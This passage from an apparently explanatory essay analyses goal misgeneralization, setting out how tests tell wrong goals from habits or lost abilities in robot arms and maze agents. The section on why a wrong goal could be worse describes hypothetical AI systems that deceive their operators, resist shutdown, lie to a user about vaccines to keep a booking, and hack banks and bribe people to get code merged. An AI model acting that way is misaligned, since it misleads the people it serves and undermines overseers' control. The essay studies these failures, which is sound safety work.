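This is close to contingency degradation and has the same difficulty with frozen weights. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but that the training process that produced it is. That conclusion helps explain where the policy's behaviour came from, but it is less useful for predicting what the robot will do next. A frozen policy may also still adapt if it has a memory or can read a message.

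### Which goal, and which abilities

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each measures how well a formal model fits a system. One problem they raise is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. A policy that goes to a corner may be pursuing the corner, the sight of two walls meeting or distance from its starting point.

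Devaluation tests share this problem, but they aren't arbitrary. Whether a red lamp reduces the number of trips the robot makes is a fact about the policy, even if people disagree about what to call the behavior.

Researchers need to check separately whether a policy has lost the ability to do the intended task. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the policy act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of the intended task in the new setting, or become capable with a little tuning. The two definitions could classify the robot arms that returned to an object's old position differently. π0.5 could often reach the moved object once researchers weakened one of its pathways, so it had kept much of the necessary ability. π0 did not recover in this way, so it would meet the stricter definition only if brief further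 training enabled it to do the task.

### What each verdict predicts

The next table gives the predictions for a policy that returns to an old location, assuming its inputs contain enough information to detect each change.

| Change | Wrong goal | Location-bound habit | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual route is blocked | Finds another route | Finds another route only if its stored responses cover the new layout | Gets stuck or wanders |
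| The old location becomes worthless | Stops going there | Keeps going there | Behaves no more sensibly than before |
| A new means of getting there appears | Uses it if it is better | Ignores it | Probably fails to use it |
| Retraining lowers the value of the location | Changes its behaviour from every start | Changes only where training alters its responses | Still needs to learn the missing skill |

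Blocking a route is the least informative of these changes. The maze agents reached the corner in layouts they had never seen, so a habit that responds to a picture of the whole maze could produce a detour. A policy that pursues a goal can also fail to take a detour because its predictions are out of date, as the successor-representation learner did when it headed for the barrier.

Giving the robot a new way to reach the same goal is a more revealing test. Suppose a moving walkway now runs to the left end of the shelf, and the cup robot has ridden it on other errands. If the robot's goal is to reach the left end, it should take the walkway when that is quicker, but if the familiar room merely triggers the drive, it should drive as before.

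Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice before the Covid pandemic. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. An assistant acting out of habit might book the restaurant anyway. In their example, the assistant also tells Alice that vaccinated people can't catch the virus, to change her mind. If nobody trained it to make such arguments, it has found a new way to get the booking, which is evidence of a goal.

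The predictions about retraining have the least direct support, because the experiments on retraining did not first establish which kind of control the policy had. In the two-stage training by Brown and Young, for example, the lasting pull of an old target could have been a goal or a habit. The scores they gave to objects predicted choices by the rule

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

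Coherent scores don't establish that a policy has stable goals, even though nothing in training required the coherence, because a score could equally measure how strongly the sight of an object triggers an approach. The method used to predict the scores was inspired by psychological models of associative learning.

Better feedback can't correct a policy if training never exposes the error. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. They then placed cheese all over the maze and had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judge which of the agent's attempts were better. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it in place of the original reward for another 25 million steps in the original mazes. The agent's score with cheese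 in random places improved for seven of the ten sizes of the region where cheese appeared in training, but not when the training cheese was always exactly in the corner. In those mazes, going to the corner always meant reaching the cheese, so even a perfect reward model would have had no error to correct.

### Why a wrong goal could be worse than incompetence

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while one that has lost its abilities can only cause accidents. An advanced system might also deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, because either would help it achieve almost any goal. Shah and colleagues give the example of a programming system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code, but once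 the system knows enough about the world, it hacks into banks and bribes people to click.

This argument assumes that the system's abilities survive in a new setting and that it chooses actions it has never practised because of what they will lead to. A robot with a location-bound habit may drive skilfully round the furniture to the wrong place, but the habit would not lead it to disable a person who might stop it. The devaluation and contingency tests are useful here because they check whether a system chooses actions for their consequences, as the argument assumes.

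Competent behaviour can be worse than random behaviour even if it isn't goal-directed, so evidence of such coherent failures does not show which kind of control is responsible. In the coloured-sphere experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent did worse by following a bad guide than it would have by moving at random. A habit of following would have been enough to produce this result.

Habits can also do harm by persisting after they stop being useful. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields protected it and destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In attempts of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long attempts. It could see the whole grid, so it could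 see that no monsters were left. Nobody tested whether it would have stopped if shields had become worthless in some other way, but it behaved as one would expect of a habit.

Further learning may come too late to prevent harm. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn to chop trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As its skill improved, it cut down nearly every tree, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some. When the researchers changed the environment so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent. A robot arm that closes its gripper where a cup used to be could injure someone whose hand is now there, whether or not the arm has a goal.

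Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether failures will be coherent at all. They divide a system's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the cup stands half a metre from the left end of the shelf. One robot always closes its gripper at the left end. Another closes its gripper at the left end half the time and one metre to the right of that end the other half. Both have an average squared error of 0.25 square metres, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

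Hägele and colleagues tested language models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

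That is some evidence against the most alarming version of the argument, but the models were from 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The result also doesn't carry over to the robot arms, some of which returned to an object's old place almost every time. This measure also can't distinguish habits from wrong goals, because both produce bias. Averaging many attempts reduces variance, but it wouldn't correct a location-bound habit, which would send the robot to the left end every time.

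Greater capability might also help prevent goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that more capable systems should be better at finding or creating the rare training cases in which a wrong goal loses reward.

### When one policy does both

A policy may be goal-directed in one situation and habitual in another, or both kinds of control may affect the same trip. The agents-and-devices test can handle some mixtures, but its answer depends on which explanations the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues scored a trajectory that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation scored 64.5, an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3. The lowest score wins, so the verdict would have been "device" if the observer had not allowed for switching.

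The maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It might have two goals, one goal and one habit, or two habits. To find out, an experimenter would have to devalue the cheese and the corner separately. The two opposing pathways in π0.5 might likewise both be habitual, and evidence of planning, like that found in the Sokoban player, wouldn't be enough to tell.

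A mixture of habitual and goal-directed control could be more harmful than a simple habit. If a familiar room triggers a trip and a planner then works out the route, the robot could get around new obstacles to reach a destination nobody wants any more. It would look goal-directed if someone blocked its path, but an operator who had only tested what happens when the destination is devalued would see a habit, and might conclude that a closed door would stop the robot.
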